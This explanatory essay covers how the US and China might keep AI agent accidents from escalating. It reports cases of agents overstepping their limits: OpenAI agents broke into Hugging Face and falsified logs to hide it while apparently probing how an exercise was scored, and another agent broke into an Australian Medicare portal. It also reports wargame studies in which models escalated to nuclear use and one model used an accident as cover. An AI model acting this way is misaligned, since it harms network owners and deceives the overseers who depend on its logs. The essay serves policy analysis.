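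## Can rivals keep an AI accident from becoming a conflict?

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed never to attack each other's hospitals or power grids, an AI system could break the rule without either government wanting it to. Companies now run agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and an agent may break into someone else's network because that is the quickest way to finish its task. The network's owner can't easily tell whether the intruder is a spy, a criminal or a badly supervised program. If something vital has stopped working, the victim's government may decide how to respond before the company running the agent knows anything has happened.

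Accidents of this kind make any rule harder to sustain because, like vague wording in the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, they lead a rival to mistake honest behaviour for a breach more often. Suppose each state recognises 80% of real breaches. If accidents raise the rate of such mistakes to 30%, restraint requires a patience of 0.83. If the two governments can explain most accidents to each other, so that the rate falls to 10%, restraint requires only 0.63.

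### Two intrusions that nobody ordered

In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise. They tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. OpenAI's technical report of August dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the exercise was scored. A victim would have been unlikely to guess that motive, and falsified logs usually suggest a human intruder. Both companies are American, so the attack caused no dispute between governments.

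The other case did cross a border. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data there. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

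| Event | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency responsible for Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's staff notice the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 92 |

OpenAI had written to an address meant for security tips from the public, where the message sat for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI later admitted that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

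The two delays had different causes. OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach until August, when it found it while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It then knew for about a month without telling the Australian government. A legal deadline could shorten the second delay, but only closer monitoring of agents while they work could shorten the first. During both delays, only OpenAI, a private company, could say that the breach was an accident, so the American government could not have warned Australia.

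The harm was small and Australia is an American ally, so the main result was anger in Canberra. Beijing would probably have been less patient. It already accuses the US National Security Agency of attacking Chinese infrastructure, and an American program found inside a Chinese health ministry would have looked like another attack.

### What do language models advise in a crisis?

AI could also affect how a government responds to an accident, if officials ask a language model what to do. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues tested how models behaved when running eight imaginary countries. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and a few arms races ended in nuclear use. It also cites a simulated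 US–China crisis in which models could be more aggressive than human national-security experts.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London built a longer game for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played it 21 times as the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, both players announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match, without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Players used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games and reached all-out nuclear war three times. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

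Payne also built accidents into the game. Now and then the software replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew the move was accidental. This happened in 86% of the games. One model reasoned that its own accident gave it cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. Two of the three all-out wars began when an accident turned a lesser nuclear move by GPT-5.2 into the largest possible attack. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, but it used them in every game that had one.

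The set-up encouraged escalation. The scenarios had game-like victory conditions, every game produced a winner, and some players were told that their opportunity might not come again. There were only 21 games, and no human players for comparison.

Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use in a larger and simpler test. They gave eight models thousands of variations of 151 scenarios, asked each question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model selected nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, but selected nuclear threats in 8–22%.

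Part of the difference comes from counting games instead of answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices, counting both players. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, a game would have a 47% chance of at least one use (1 − 0.98³¹). That is half of what Payne observed, so competition between the players probably explains much of the rest.

The models in the larger test were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models picked a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, though some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. The test was multiple choice and in English, and it had no human answers for comparison. It also didn't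 let the models ask for more information, which an adviser should do first if an attack might be an accident.

These experiments are poor evidence of how likely a war is, but they give officials good reason not to rely on any single answer from a model. AI Frontiers argues that this line of research misses the point, because leaders will never hand a nuclear decision to a machine. An American defence law calls for a human in the loop. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, currently Xi, can order a launch. A study of over 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese army found none about nuclear decisions. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear powers, including Russia, as having said in some form that humans will keep control, a looser count than the four clear commitments described earlier.

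This is persuasive about the order to launch but less so about advice, because a president may unknowingly read a summary that an aide wrote with a model. The same essay also argues that AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war. Missiles that manoeuvre can cut the time for checking a warning from 15–30 minutes to less than ten, faked images have already misled heads of state, and leaders in a hurry tend to fix on the first idea they hear. All of this would make an accident more dangerous, since governments would have less time to find out what had happened.

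### What did hotlines and naval talks achieve?

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 to prevent such delays. It was a teleprinter link, not a telephone, so each side wrote in its own language and had time to think before replying. Operators tested it every hour. In June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were heading to the area only to help the ship. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the Arab–Israeli war.

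A hotline helps after something has gone wrong, while the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement was also meant to prevent accidents. American and Soviet crews had harassed each other for years, and their ships had collided in the Sea of Japan in 1967. The two navies agreed to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at each other's ships. Naval officers met privately every year to review specific incidents, and they kept the agreement working through the hostile early 1980s. But while two crews that nearly collide both know it at once, the owner of an AI agent may learn of its intrusion weeks before or after the victim does.

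The United States and China signed an agreement on maritime consultations in 1998. It didn't help much in April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, the damaged American plane landed on the island, and for hours Chinese officials didn't answer the US ambassador's calls. The two countries set up a defence telephone link in 2008, but China still refused to talk during some disputes. It cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart.

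Chinese officials may have stayed silent in 2001 partly because nobody had yet told them what to say. In the later cases, Beijing withheld contact as a protest. It has also long objected to rules for encounters near its coast, because they make American surveillance there safer. That objection applies less to AI accidents, because Chinese companies run agents too and Beijing may one day need to explain an accident itself.

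Contacts had improved by late 2026. Global Times reports that the two militaries held their fourth meeting on crisis communication in Washington on 2–3 November and their maritime consultations in Shanghai on 18–20 November. In Shanghai they reviewed how well both sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and chose topics for 2027. The Chinese navy called the exchanges "candid, practical and constructive", according to Arab News. Neither outlet mentions AI, but the experience officers gain from reviewing near-collisions every year could be useful for reviewing incidents involving runaway agents.

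### A design for the incident channel

The AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September still lacked most details two months later. Bessent wanted each government to be able to alert the other quickly when a serious incident involves a model from its own country. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reported that Bessent also did not say whether the channel was working yet.

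Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist interviewed by VOA, thinks the United States and China first need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, because a government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. A 2025 California law gave AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 gave operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious cyber incident. California's deadlines are too long for a crisis, and China's applies to the victims, who don't know whose agent caused the incident. A better law would require a developer to report within an hour of discovering that its agent has entered a foreign system without permission, even if it can't yet explain why.

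The governments then need a threshold for warning each other. Triolo expects unauthorised access by an agent to count, while Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the United States proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats. Nobody knows how bad an incident is in its first hour, so a test based on where the agent went would be easier to apply than one that requires proof of harm. Entry into a hospital, a power or water company, a bank or a government network would require immediate notice, and the two sides could exchange monthly lists of lesser intrusions. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

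Most alerts should go to technical staff who are on duty day and night. Triolo suggests placing these staff in existing AI safety institutions, which in the United States could mean CAISI. The chairs of the AI dialogue, a treasury secretary and a vice-premier, can't do this job. The staff need standing permission to acknowledge a message and share basic facts, so they don't have to wait for a political decision, as Chinese officials may have done in 2001. Written messages and daily tests would help, as they did on the 1963 line. If a test that morning showed the line was working, a failure to reply would probably be deliberate.

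The first message can be short, but it should state which systems the agent entered, when, whether it is still running, and how to block it. The sender can keep the model, its code and its training secret. Software flaws are harder to disclose, because the victim needs to know how the agent got in, but hospitals in the sender's country may have the same flaw. The sender could first send instructions for fixing the flaw, then explain it once its own hospitals are safe. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

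Finally, either government might lie, by denying an accident it knew about or describing a deliberate attack as an accident. Suppose a victim thinks the two explanations equally likely, and its rival would volunteer a warning after 60% of accidents but only 10% of attacks. A warning then lowers the chance of an attack from 50% to 14%, and silence raises it to 69%. If companies are so slow that warnings follow only 10% of accidents, the victim learns nothing from either a warning or silence. If warnings still follow 60% of accidents but attackers learn to send a false one half the time, a warning lowers the chance of an attack only to 45%.

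A warning is more believable if the sender also does something an attacker would rather avoid, such as stopping the agent at a stated time and helping to repair the damage. Governments should be free to answer "we don't know yet" and to correct an honest mistake without penalty. If a government knowingly issues a false denial, the victim should treat it as a breach of the duty to warn, even if the intrusion was an accident. The victim could publish the messages and suspend other cooperation on AI, but it should keep the line open because the next warning might be true.

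### One accident, hour by hour

Suppose an American company's AI agent is comparing prices for medical equipment. It gets into a network shared by 12 hospitals in a Chinese city and changes settings, which shuts down their patient record systems. The US Navy happens to be exercising near Taiwan that week.

| Hours since the shutdown | Without the channel | With the channel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hospitals turn ambulances away. Staff suspect a fault. | The hospitals also report the failure to China's duty staff. |
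| 3 | Investigators trace the intrusion to an American data centre. | China's duty staff send the times and network addresses to their American counterparts, who acknowledge them within 15 minutes. |
| 5 | The White House says that the United States had nothing to do with it. | The American staff reply that they don't know yet, and ask the data centre who was using those machines. |
| 8 | The company notices the agent's odd behaviour. Its lawyers want to be certain before telling anyone. | The company stops the agent and saves its records. The American staff tell China the exact time. |
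| 10 | Chinese state media report a patient's death and blame Washington. | Chinese technicians confirm that the intrusion ended at that time. The company lists the settings that the agent changed. |
| 14 | China puts its cyber forces on alert. American agencies notice and do the same. | Most of the hospitals are working again. |
| 24 | China disables the booking system of an American port. | Beijing demands compensation and a full explanation. |
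| 72 | The company tells Washington, which has to withdraw its denial. | Washington sends a written account of the accident. |

The White House's denial in the first version is sincere, since no official knew about the agent, but Beijing would still remember it as a lie. The channel can't undo the harm, and a patient might die in either version, but it gives China a reason to wait and a way to check what Washington says.

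The second version depends on the American staff finding the right company within five hours. OpenAI needed a week to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face, even though Hugging Face had announced the break-in. If the agent ran on a model that anyone can download, there might be no developer monitoring it, and the staff would have to identify whoever had rented the machines. At hour 24 they might still be answering "we don't know yet", and Beijing would have to decide whether to believe them. The two governments could rehearse by releasing a harmless agent into a test network and timing how long each side takes to trace it, stop it and tell the other.
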